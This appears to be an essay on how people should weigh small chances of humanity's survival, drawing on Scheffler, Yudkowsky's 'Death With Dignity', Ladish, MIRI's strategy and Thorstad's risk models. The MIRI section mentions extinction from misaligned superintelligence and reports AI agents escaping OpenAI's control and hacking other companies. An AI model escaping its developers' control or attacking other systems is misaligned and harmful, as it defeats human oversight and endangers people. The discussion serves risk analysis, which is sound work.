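Callard thinks that the last generation will have to be better and braver than people are now. She recalls the passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 who rose up against their hijackers on 11 September 2001. She thinks it takes extraordinary courage to care so much in the face of certain death, even if people who will die anyway might seem to lose nothing by doing some good first. The passengers could tell themselves that they were saving others, but the last generation will have no later people to save, and Callard says she doesn't know what it could care about so deeply.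 She wants scientists and politicians to delay the end for as long as possible while scholars in the humanities prepare people for it.

If Scheffler is right, the plan of having a good time before the end has a flaw, because people convinced of their extinction would enjoy many things less. James's narrator tries to enjoy books, music, food and wine but rarely feels pleasure, though Scheffler does not insist on this detail. Becoming convinced of doom could therefore reduce the near-term good that acting as if doomed is supposed to protect. A person can avoid some of this loss by choosing as though p were zero without believing it. Scheffler considers only certain extinction, so his argument leaves open how much confidence a 2 percent chance of survival would support.

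He also thinks people have reasons of their own to work on problems such as climate change and nuclear proliferation, rather than give up, because so much of what they value depends on future generations. In the break-even test, this makes V larger even for someone who feels no duty to people not yet born.

### Which goods survive certain doom

If extinction were certain to come in ten years, people's actions before then would lose value mainly to the extent that their benefits would have arrived after those ten years.

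| Good | Value if extinction in ten years is certain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relief of severe pain | Unchanged while the patient lives | The patient benefits at once |
| Friendship and company | Mostly kept, perhaps increased | Friends comfort each other, though some of their shared interests may lose their point |
| Work finished in time, such as a play or a repaired roof | Kept for the years left | People can enjoy it before the end |
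| Games | Probably kept | Winning at Monopoly never mattered outside the game |
| Upkeep of hospitals, courts and water supplies | Kept until the end | People use them every day |
| Reforms and institutions meant to last for generations | Mostly lost | Most of the people they would serve will never live |
| Research needing decades | Lost, apart from any interest in doing it | Nobody will be alive to use the result |

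The entries for pain, friendship and games follow Scheffler, who has doubts about the last two. People enjoy games partly as a break from things that matter, so games may lose their appeal if little else matters. Only some work on institutions stays worthwhile. A court that settles disputes this year is worth keeping open, but a constitutional reform that would take thirty years to work is not worth starting.

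Bendell's questions divide in a similar way. Making peace with other people is as valuable before extinction as before a collapse. But learning to make aspirin on a small scale, which he also recommends looking into, is useful only if some people outlive the industries that make it now.

Even a small chance of survival gives some expected value to benefits that would come after the danger. For example, research might produce a treatment that would help 1,000 patients a year for thirty years, with the danger again ten years away. If the treatment were ready in eight years, it would help 2,000 patients before the danger and, if humanity survived, 28,000 afterwards. The expected total is 2,560 patients at a 2 percent chance of survival, compared with 2,000 if extinction is certain. If the treatment took twelve years, it could only help patients after the danger, so the expected total would be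 600 at a 2 percent chance of survival and zero if extinction is certain.

### From very probable to certain

In James's novel, most people have accepted that the infertility is permanent. The government hopes it may be temporary and opens national porn shops to keep up interest in sex. Then a woman becomes pregnant. The novel shows what people can lose by treating very probable extinction as certain, though fiction is not evidence about the actual odds.

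Acting as if doomed means choosing whatever act has the largest near-term good. By the break-even test, adjusted for acts that change V as well as p, another act is better when

p₁V₁ − p₀V₀ > N₀ − N₁.

Rounding the probability of survival, p, down to zero is harmless only if no available act would raise pV, where V is the value of survival, by more than the near-term good it sacrifices. A low p does not guarantee that no such act exists.

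Many everyday choices, such as whether to visit a sick friend this evening, usually have no effect on p or V. In these cases, acting as if extinction is certain leads to the same choice as acting on any other probability of survival.

Rounding a small chance of survival to zero can also be harmless when more is at stake. Suppose a burst of radiation from a dying star may reach Earth in ten years. It has a 2 percent chance of missing, and no shelter would work, so the risk is fixed. A hospital must choose between a treatment that would help 30,000 people but take twelve years to develop, and a pain clinic that would help 5,000 people before the burst arrives. If the hospital counts each patient equally, the treatment is worth 2 percent of 30,000, or 600 patients, and the clinic is worth 5,000. Someone who rounds 2 percent to zero values the treatment at nothing instead of 600, but still correctly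 chooses the clinic.

Even here, rounding is safe only because the treatment would help so few people. If it would help 10,000 patients a year, its expected benefit would be 6,000 patients, and the hospital should choose it over the clinic. Nobody in this example can change the chance of survival, but people can still change what survivors would have. Survivors would also need schools and seed stocks, which a society certain of its doom might run down.

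Another example replaces the burst of radiation with an asteroid that a spacecraft might deflect. Humanity's chance of survival is 2 percent, and one more mission would raise it to 2.1 percent. The same money could save 100,000 people from disease. Someone acting as if extinction is certain would spend it on the disease, because on that assumption the mission helps no one. But the mission would save about 8.2 million lives in expectation, 82 times as many as fighting the disease would. It would still be the better choice if its planners had overestimated its effect fiftyfold.

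A chance of survival can be too small to show up in Franzen's ten thousand scenarios and still matter. Suppose scientists ran a reliable computer model of some danger ten thousand times, independently, and humanity died out in every run. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, they could rule out only survival probabilities above about 3 in 10,000. A decision that gave up a chance of that size would lose about 2.5 million lives in expectation. Franzen's scenarios can rule out much less, because they were one person's thoughts about politics and human nature.

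People who round a small chance of survival down to zero overlook losses as well as missed gains. If a profitable experiment would cut humanity's chance of survival from 2 percent to 1 percent, they would count the profit but not the expected loss of about 82 million lives.

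## The case for improving the odds without betting on a rescue

A small chance of survival can be hard to work for, even for someone who refuses to round it down to zero. If the chance is a tenth of a percent, a project that doubles it still leaves extinction almost certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a way to cope with this in an April 2022 LessWrong post known as "Death With Dignity". Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of extinction from AI. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals that people intend. He thought survival was out of reach, so he said people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

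### Scoring effort in log odds

Yudkowsky measures dignity by the log odds of humanity's survival, not by calm acceptance. When an imaginary reader in the post asks whether to stop fighting, he replies that stopping would not improve those odds. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, even if the chance still rounds to zero. If the chance is 0.1 percent, doubling the odds ten times would bring it to about 50 percent. Yudkowsky grants that enough bits could save humanity, but he expects only a handful and warns people not to set their hearts on more.

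*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary on the same forum, explains the purpose of the new goal. People who care about something they will probably fail to achieve often do nothing. They could try to change this tendency, but that is hard. They could persuade themselves that some plan will probably work, but that false belief would lead to others and then to silly decisions. Or they could change their goal from survival to raising the log odds of survival, which they can achieve even if humanity dies out.

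Changing the goal in this way does little harm to decisions, because the option with the best log odds of survival also has the best chance. But averaging the log odds across possible outcomes can lead to worse choices. For example, a project might be equally likely to raise a 1 percent chance of survival to 4 percent or to lower it to 0.1 percent. Overall, it would double the chance to about 2 percent. But the possible gain is 2.0 bits and the possible loss is 3.3, so someone who maximised average dignity would turn it down.

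Counting bits also doesn't settle how much people should sacrifice, because a bit adds far less to the probability of survival near zero than in the middle of the scale. Yudkowsky's own effort is consistent with this. He says he fought hardest when survival seemed about 50 percent likely, and partly burned himself out. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), which puts the chance of survival at perhaps 3 or 5 percent, also recommends smaller sacrifices when effort has little effect. It describes this as a trade between a person's selves in different possible worlds, who work harder where their work would matter more and spend more time on hobbies where it would matter less.

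Yudkowsky published his post on April Fools' Day, and it ends with the imaginary reader asking whether it is all a joke. He answers, "Why, of course!" and then advises the reader to decide by figuring out what is true. His colleague Rob Bensinger explained in a comment that only this answer and the title were jokes. The title announced death with dignity as MIRI's new strategy, and Bensinger pointed out that expecting doom is not a strategy. He said the rest was sincere, although "0%" was not meant literally. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of MIRI's leaders, had both endorsed the comment.

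Bensinger also denied that everyone at MIRI was as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. A year earlier he had surveyed its researchers, and the five who replied put the chance of a bad outcome at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. By the first three estimates, humanity had about a one-in-three chance of a good outcome, which is high enough that people could notice progress without a special unit.

### Why not assume that the plan will work

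The imaginary reader has a clever scheme for saving the world. There are strong arguments that it will fail, but the reader wants to act as if it will succeed, because "we're all dead anyways" if it doesn't. This reasoning resembles the dead-anyway effect. If nothing matters if humanity dies, people should apparently plan only for the cases where their scheme works.

The mistake is to treat the scheme as the only way to survive. Let a be the probability that its main assumption is true, s the chance of survival if the assumption is true, and t the chance if it is false. Then

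p = as + (1 − a)t.

The reader ignores humanity's chance of survival if the assumption is false. Suppose the assumption has a 20 percent chance of being true, and humanity's chance of survival without the scheme is 2 percent either way. Suppose also that the scheme raises that chance to 5 percent if the assumption is true, but lowers it to 1 percent if the assumption is false, because it takes people and money from other work. The overall chance of survival then drops from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, so the scheme makes extinction more likely even though it helps in the case its supporter cares about.

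Yudkowsky also observes that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unwelcome possibility, they reason that they would be doomed if it were true, so they may as well assume it is false. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all of them are true falls quickly with each one added.

| Chance that each assumption is true | One assumption | Two assumptions | Five assumptions |
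|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.03% |

Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The probability is higher if the assumptions tend to be true together, but a person who has lost count of them can't calculate it. Yudkowsky says that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once in a lifetime.

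He expects optimism to distort even the first estimate. In an untested field where many things can go wrong, he gives a plan that seems certain to work perhaps a 50 percent chance, and a plan that seems to have a 40 percent chance no chance at all. These numbers are guesses, but it is plausible that the real odds are lower than they seem. He notes that when engineers are wrong about rocketry, their rocket usually explodes sooner than they expected rather than flying perfectly on half the fuel.

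### Preparing for an unexpected opening

If careful plans will probably fail too, the case for realism needs another reason. Yudkowsky's reason concerns what he calls the surviving worlds, the possible futures in which humanity survives. He thinks that in most of them, people faced their situation honestly and kept working on it until something unexpectedly went well, and then had the resources and good sense to use the opportunity.

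Even if this description is accurate, it doesn't show that realism helps. Imagine 100 possible worlds. In 99 of them, people are realistic and each world has a 2 percent chance of survival. In the other, people gamble on a scheme and have a 10 percent chance. About 95 percent of survivors would then live in realistic worlds, even though gambling was five times as likely to succeed. The approaches should be compared by how much each raises the chance of survival, but nobody can observe the surviving worlds to measure that.

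A better reason to prepare for surprises in general is that a lucky break of some kind is more likely than a specific one. If ten surprises could each open a way to survive, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 9.6 percent. Preparation that would help with any of them is then better than preparation for just one, even if it is only a fifth as useful when the surprise comes.

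Bensinger's suggestions in the same discussion were mostly of this kind. He wanted people to think more clearly, resolve their disagreements about AI, and build teams that could run good experiments as soon as somebody had a promising idea. They could also recruit physicists, who might approach the problem differently. An asteroid defence programme could similarly keep rockets and trained crews ready before anyone knows which deflection method will work.

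### Why keep ethical limits

Yudkowsky's reader next proposes lying about humanity's chances to keep people calm and raise money. Yudkowsky objects that if good people lie, others can't learn anything from what they say, and good people lose the ability to coordinate. If an opening appeared, they would need help from people they had deceived. He adds that screaming about doom in the streets would also do harm, by making belief in the danger look foolish.

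Yudkowsky thinks many people are bad at judging when an exception is justified. Some people, if asked why they shouldn't rob a bank and give the money to the poor, immediately think of the chance of being caught, the cost of insuring banks and the effects of living in a society where nobody trusts anyone. Others notice the help to the poor but not the damage to everyone else. He advises this second group to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* similarly advises that an action far outside normal behaviour that looks bad to a lot of people probably is bad.

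Yudkowsky also asks why anyone should violate their ethics if the world will end anyway. This argument is weaker, because a plan that adds one percentage point to the chance of survival is worth about 82 million expected lives, even though it probably won't save the world. A low chance of success is a reason to follow ethical rules only if breaking them would add almost nothing, or if the rules matter for more than their effects. Yudkowsky does believe that no extreme and unethical act would save the world.

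One commenter was willing to break ethical rules to improve the odds of success by 1 in 100,000, arguing that what matters is what happens, not how hard people try. If the improvement is a rise in probability, it would be worth about 82,000 expected lives. The commenter's ideas included propaganda and delaying the development of computer chips by a few years to give researchers more time. Another participant replied that most people misjudge such small effects, and are often wrong even about whether the effect is good or bad.

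Arithmetic supports that answer. If humanity's chance of survival is 2 percent, a plan with a 1-in-1,000 risk of halving it has an expected loss as large as the gain this commenter hoped for. Few people can estimate the side effects of a propaganda campaign that precisely, and the commenter admitted to estimating probabilities below 1 percent poorly. Yudkowsky advised stepping back rather than damaging the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for an opportunity.

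Someone else in the discussion suspected that people who dislike breaking rules use hidden side effects as an excuse, and stop looking for more of them once they have the answer they want. The warning is fair, but it applies at least as much to the inventor of a scheme.

### Playing to outs

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), accepted for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He objected to the slogan "dying with dignity", noting that when he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He found a better model in the card game Magic: The Gathering. Because limiting the damage usually just delays defeat, a player who is far behind does better to work out which cards could still win the game, called outs, and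 to play so as to win if one of them turns up.

A card player with forty cards left in the deck may be certain to lose unless the next card is one of two particular cards. The chance of that is 5 percent, and the player should give up almost anything else to prepare for it, since losing narrowly is no better than losing badly. Sometimes the best play depends on two unlikely events. Justis Mills, a Magic player whose comment appears in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), gives the example of a 10 percent chance followed by an independent 30 percent chance, which together give a 3 percent chance of winning. Relying on both is sensible if every alternative is worse and the player knows how small the chance is.

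Outside card games, people don't know their outs, so Ladish expected to spend much of the time looking for them. That could mean searching for new approaches to alignment, talented researchers, or policies that slow the race to build AI. He said he knew of no outs at the time and was working on things that an out might require.

He also distinguished convenient assumptions from steps that any successful plan would need. If survival depends on five independent things going right, each with a 20 percent chance, then doubling the chance of one of them doubles the chance of survival, from 0.032 to 0.064 percent. That increase would save about 2.6 million lives in expectation, so the work may easily pass the break-even test. Someone who assumed the other four would go right would estimate the increase at 20 percentage points, which is 625 times too high and could lead them to make sacrifices that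 the real increase doesn't justify.

Several commenters on Ladish's post thought the comparison with Magic was dangerous. Joe Collman stressed that people never know all their outs. A group that plays for the ones it can think of may unknowingly destroy others, for instance by alienating a government whose help would later have been decisive. Another commenter imagined 100 people playing to their outs with no shared leadership, and expected them to undermine one another. One might keep quiet to win the trust of AI companies while another campaigned against them.

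Another objection was that only winning matters in a card game, while in life the harm a measure does matters too. By the same break-even test, a painful measure might be worthwhile if it added 2 percentage points to the chance of survival but not if it added 0.02.

Ladish replied that the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had hurt their motivation. Collman worried that even a few people could do great harm, because causing damage is much easier than solving the problem. Ladish thought that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. But the cult still killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

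Yudkowsky's original post affected readers differently. One said that aiming to die with dignity felt like giving up, and doubted that they would fight as hard for it as for survival. Another said the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. Ladish was very confident that the dignity framing was bad for him, but not that his own slogan would be better for most people. These are a few people's accounts of their own moods, and those who gave up entirely are unlikely to have joined the discussion.

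The slogans may suit different moments. One commenter needed a period of mourning in 2017 to accept how bad the situation looked, but did not want to spend every working day in that mood.

### Later versions

*A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* compares about ten essays on the subject and mostly sides with Yudkowsky. It expresses doubt that many people can think a plan very unlikely to work and still feel motivated by it. Those who can may really be aiming to play their outs as well as possible, which sounds like Yudkowsky's idea of dignity.

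One of the essays, by TurnTrout, argues that looking for dignified plans is different from looking for plans to rescue one's mother. The collection's author thinks the two differ only for people who are bad at making dignified plans. When the author's wife was diagnosed with cancer, the author tried many things to avoid later regretting an untried one that might have helped. She was well five years later. Wanting to avoid regret led to much the same search for treatments as wanting to save her would have.

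Johannes Mayer, another of the essayists, says that he has felt at peace while expecting doom and working against it, without redefining success. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a post that credits its main idea to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also proposes no new goal. It argues that humanity's future could be so large that even a small chance of saving it is worth as much, in expectation, as saving a planetary civilisation. It recommends that people let themselves feel the bad news and then carry on maximising expected value as usual.

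But if survival is worth that much, the same calculation could require almost any sacrifice and lead back to the all-in strategy. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* limits the sacrifice for practical reasons. People need rest, friends and enjoyment to work well, and someone who puts off all pleasure until after the danger may never have any. The author still refuses to retire to the countryside, because a very good future remains possible. The practical reasons support keeping life tolerable for the person doing the work, but they don't settle how much that person should give to other people's near-term good.

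### What MIRI did next

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky predicted that in the end nobody would listen to people who understood the danger. In 2023 MIRI's leaders were surprised by how many people listened. His article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees for their probability of doomsday. Meanwhile, AI was improving faster than some at MIRI had expected, which left less time for technical research to succeed.

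Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced the resulting change of strategy in 2024. MIRI would probably put policy and communication ahead of research, and its main aim was an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan MIRI knew of. One person at MIRI disagreed in a footnote, arguing that the institute was better at research and that influencing AI companies would achieve more over the next few years than lobbying. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical work. Ladish had made much the same complaint about Yudkowsky's pessimism.

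The change fits Yudkowsky's advice to watch for unexpected openings. But the opening came from public opinion, which he had written off, rather than from the technical work that MIRI had pursued for most of its history. His forecast that nobody would listen shows how easily someone can mistake a small chance for none, even while urging others to be realistic.

MIRI's later statements put more weight on what people can still prevent. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but say that a sufficiently aggressive policy could avert it. Yudkowsky and Soares took this case to the public in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI published a draft treaty alongside it. The title's prediction applies only if someone builds superintelligence,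 so humanity's overall chance of survival could be much higher, depending on how likely people are to prevent that. In economists' terms, the book treats the danger as a behaviour-dependent risk.

Soares makes the same distinction in an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). He compares the title to a warning that everyone on a bus will die if it goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus on the way down, but the passengers should stop the bus before they debate the exact odds. He wants the United States and China to monitor advanced computer chips as they would nuclear material, and believes an agreement between the two would be enough.

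Stopping a bus, however, delays the passengers by a few minutes, while halting work on superintelligence would delay whatever good it might do, including the much longer lives that Bostrom hopes for. The odds therefore matter more than the comparison suggests. Soares can reply that a halt preserves the option of building superintelligence later, when the risk may be lower.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, written a year after the book appeared, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) celebrated "still being alive and fighting" and gave away 1,000 electronic copies. They also described a summer in which AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control and hacked other companies. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, sees political progress in the same period. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he reports that the British MP Alex Sobel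 introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States. Even if both bills became law, China would still have to join the agreement Soares wants.

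## How much effort can change a small chance

Two people can agree on what humanity's survival would be worth and that its chance is 1 percent, but still disagree about whether to try to raise that chance. The break-even test judges an effort by how many percentage points it adds. That number depends on how the danger works and how the effort affects it.

### Four assumptions about effort

The table gives the percentage points that a project would add to the chance of survival, from three starting levels.

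| What the project does | From 50% | From 10% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth | 5 | 9 | 9.9 |
| Raises the chance of survival by a tenth | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Doubles the odds of survival | 16.7 | 8.2 | 1.0 |

If the chance of survival is 50 percent, cutting the risk by a tenth and raising the chance of survival by a tenth both add 5 percentage points. If the chance is 1 percent, cutting the risk by a tenth adds 9.9 points, 99 times as much as raising the chance of survival by a tenth. Counting only people now alive, that is about 812 million expected lives rather than 8.2 million.

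When the size of a danger is unknown, each unit of effort can raise the chance of survival by the same amount. Suppose a comet is heading for Earth, its mass is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 units, and each rocket can deflect one unit. Every rocket, whether the second or the fifty-first, adds one percentage point to the chance of survival. In this case, a low chance of survival is not a reason to try harder or to give up, which suits people who want to judge each project on its merits.

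An independent backup, such as a sealed refuge with a one-in-ten chance of keeping enough people alive after any catastrophe, would cut the risk by a tenth. The refuge matters only if everything else fails, so it adds most when everything else probably will. This is the best case for an all-in strategy. Five such refuges, each with an independent chance of working, would raise survival from 1 percent to about 42 percent. But anyone who puts survival at 1 percent even after people have done their best must think that nobody can build such a refuge.

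If survival depends on many things going right and a project makes only one of them more likely, the project raises the chance of survival in proportion to what it already was. Brown and the Ehrlichs both hoped for a gain of this kind. The gain shrinks as survival becomes less likely, which favors near-term good. Suppose a project saves 82 million lives in expectation when the chance of survival is 10 percent, and 8.2 million when it is 1 percent. If the project means giving up near-term good equal to saving 20 million people, it is worthwhile at 10 percent but not at 1 percent. If it means giving up the equivalent of only 5 million, it is worthwhile at both.

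Doubling the odds, which earns one of Yudkowsky's bits of dignity, is a natural measure of progress in a race between safety work and dangerous work. Suppose safety's chance of winning equals its share of all the work done. Against 99 units of dangerous work, one unit of safety work gives a 1 percent chance, and a second unit doubles the odds. If safety already has 99 units and an even chance, doubling the odds takes another 99. The table shows a much larger gain from doubling at 50 percent, but one extra unit of safety work adds only 0.25 points there, compared with 0.98 points at 1 percent. In a race like this, someone who thinks humanity is losing because hardly anyone works on safety has a good reason to work on it.

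### Ten hurdles

A 1 percent chance of survival could come from a single obstacle that is very hard to overcome, or from several moderate ones. Suppose humanity has to overcome ten independent obstacles and has a 63 percent chance of overcoming each. Its chance of overcoming them all is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1 percent. A group that removes one obstacle raises that to 0.63⁹, or about 1.6 percent. If other groups have already removed nine, removing the last one raises the chance of survival from 63 to 100 percent. Each removal multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.6, but the first adds 0.6 percentage points and the last adds 37.

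Joint effort can therefore be worthwhile when lone effort is not. If removing each hurdle means sacrificing as much near-term good as 5 percentage points of survival are worth, a group acting alone would give up 5 points to gain 0.6. Ten groups acting together would give up 50 and gain 99. Removing only eight hurdles would mean giving up 40 points to gain slightly less than 39, so the plan is worthwhile only if at least nine groups succeed. Even someone who is right to refuse to act alone may be wrong to turn down an agreement that binds everyone.

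Helping a little with every hurdle can be better than removing one of them. If more competent governments raised the chance of clearing each hurdle from 0.63 to 0.70, the chance of survival would rise to 2.8 percent.

For a group working on one hurdle, the other nine are background risk, the danger from causes its work does not affect. Suppose a pandemic has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and other dangers have a 98 percent chance of doing so. Eliminating the pandemic risk would raise the chance of survival from 1.8 to 2 percent. If the other dangers had only a 2 percent chance, the same work would raise the chance of survival from 88.2 to 98 percent, a gain 49 times as large.

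### A danger that returns every century

Background risk also includes later dangers. *High Risk, Low Reward* (Thorstad, 2023) examines how these dangers affect the value of preventing extinction now. It considers whether the common belief that extinction risk is high is compatible with another common belief, that reducing this risk is astronomically more important than, for example, fighting poverty.

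The opening section used his simplest model, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r, so that getting through the present one is worth v/r. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone raises the chance of getting through by fr. It is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv.

Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 2 percent or 98 percent. When the risk is higher, the same cut adds more percentage points to the chance of survival, but the future it makes possible is shorter, and the two effects cancel out.

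A tenth of a century of everyone's life could justify a large sacrifice. But the formula also limits the sacrifice, since even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one century. Thorstad gives the example of an action that cuts the risk by one trillionth. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that is worth less than one year of one person's life, and he thinks that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

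Applying his model to the four kinds of project gives these values, as percentages of the value of a century:

| What the project does this century | From 50% survival | From 10% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one point | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Raises the chance of survival by a tenth | 10 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Doubles the odds of survival | 33 | 9.1 | 1.0 |

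No project in the table becomes more valuable as survival becomes less likely. Even the independent backup no longer has the advantage it had at low odds.

This result depends on counting future generations. For someone who counts only people now alive, later centuries don't matter, and cutting a 98 percent risk by a tenth is worth 49 times as much as cutting a 2 percent risk by a tenth. Thorstad accepts that some work to prevent extinction may be worthwhile for the sake of people now alive, but he disputes that it is astronomically valuable.

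He then changes the model to see whether pessimism can support that claim. Measuring cuts in risk in percentage points weakens the pessimist's case further because, as the opening section showed, a cut of a given size is worth more in a safer world. It is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2 percent a century than when it is 20 percent.

Future centuries might also be better than this one, or have more people in them. That would make cutting this century's risk more valuable, especially if the risk is low. If a century's value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half the present century at a 20 percent risk and 50 times the present century at 0.2 percent. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950 times. If it grows with the cube, which might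 be right if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed, they are 60.5 and about 75 million times.

Exponential growth could overturn the result. If value grew by at least 25 percent every century forever, the expected value of the future would be infinite even at a 20 percent risk per century. Thorstad considers such growth implausible. He calculates that if income per person kept growing at 2.1 percent a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

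It doesn't help much either if today's work also protects later generations. Eliminating all risk for the next five centuries is worth only those five centuries, because humanity then faces the old risk again. If the risk is 20 percent per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

### The time of perils

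Pessimists can avoid this result if the high risk is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation becomes able to destroy itself before it learns to control its new powers, and that it is fairly safe if it survives the period in between. Thorstad, following Sagan, calls this period the time of perils.

In his model the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a lower level for good. Write S for the value of the safe future that follows. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

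fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than v. The second term, the gain from the safe future, can be much larger. The project adds fr to the chance of surviving this century, but humanity reaches the safe future only if it also survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries.

Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20 percent a century during the time of perils. His results, in centuries of value, are:

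| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Preventing extinction is extremely valuable only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do a lot to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to make the time they have left as happy as possible.

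How long the danger lasts matters even more when survival is unlikely. Suppose humanity has a 2 percent chance of getting through one dangerous century, after which the risk falls to 0.1 percent per century. Cutting the present risk by a tenth, from 98 to 88.2 percent, then adds about 98 centuries to humanity's expected future. Even raising survival from 2 to 2.2 percent adds two. But if a second, equally dangerous century follows the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds only about two centuries.

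The formula also shows when pessimism strengthens the case for effort. For a cut of a given proportion, the second term is largest when r equals 1/N. With two dangerous centuries, the value of the cut rises until the risk reaches 50 percent a century and then falls, but with only one, it rises until the risk reaches 100 percent. A person who expects a single danger followed by lasting safety can therefore consistently believe that the risk is very high and that reducing it is extremely important.

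Estimates of how long the danger will last vary widely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from a tournament on existential risk, and assumes a constant yearly chance that the current era of science will end, through extinction or through AI that transforms society. The chance of this by 2100 comes to 3.65 percent based on the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, and 30.1 percent based on those of specialists. These figures imply that the era would last another 2,000 years or so on average for superforecasters, and about 200 for specialists. The specialists expected a shorter period of danger but a higher risk of extinction by 2100, at 6 percent compared with the superforecasters' 1 percent.

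### Would the danger pass?

Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for a short time of perils. Pessimists usually blame new technology for today's risk, and future technology will probably be more powerful, so they need a reason to expect the risk to fall. Thorstad examines three possible reasons.

The first is Sagan's hope, which the philosopher Toby Ord shares, that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a large and rapid fall in risk. If wisdom means unity, he notes, two countries each contain more than 15 percent of the world's people. Even for a country with 5 percent, uniting the world would multiply the number of people its government looks after by only twenty, and he thinks pessimists need a much larger change. But this figure measures how much more a government would have at stake, not how far it could reduce the risk. For example, a united world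 might ban a weapon that no country would give up alone.

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of economic growth, the risk to humanity's survival first rises and then falls towards zero. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but in the model the risk comes from consumption, while pessimists mostly worry about technologies such as engineered diseases and AI. Safety research can also create risks. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. The model also describes what a society should spend, but each country would prefer others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

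Settling other planets is the remaining hope. It would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligence or from people determined to spread a disease. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they won't exist for millennia.

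Thorstad leaves aside the important possibility that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to control the other dangers. He says the question is too large for the paper, so his doubts don't settle the matter for people who expect AI to bring either extinction or lasting safety.

### Mistakes in the mathematics

A later paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), applies the same reasoning to published estimates, starting with a calculation by Bostrom. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for the next billion years, there would be about 10¹⁶ future lives, so reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

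The multiplication is correct only if the reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk must average less than about two in a million per century. Many people who use such calculations put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. People today may be able to lower that risk, but they have little control over the risk in the ten million centuries that follow.

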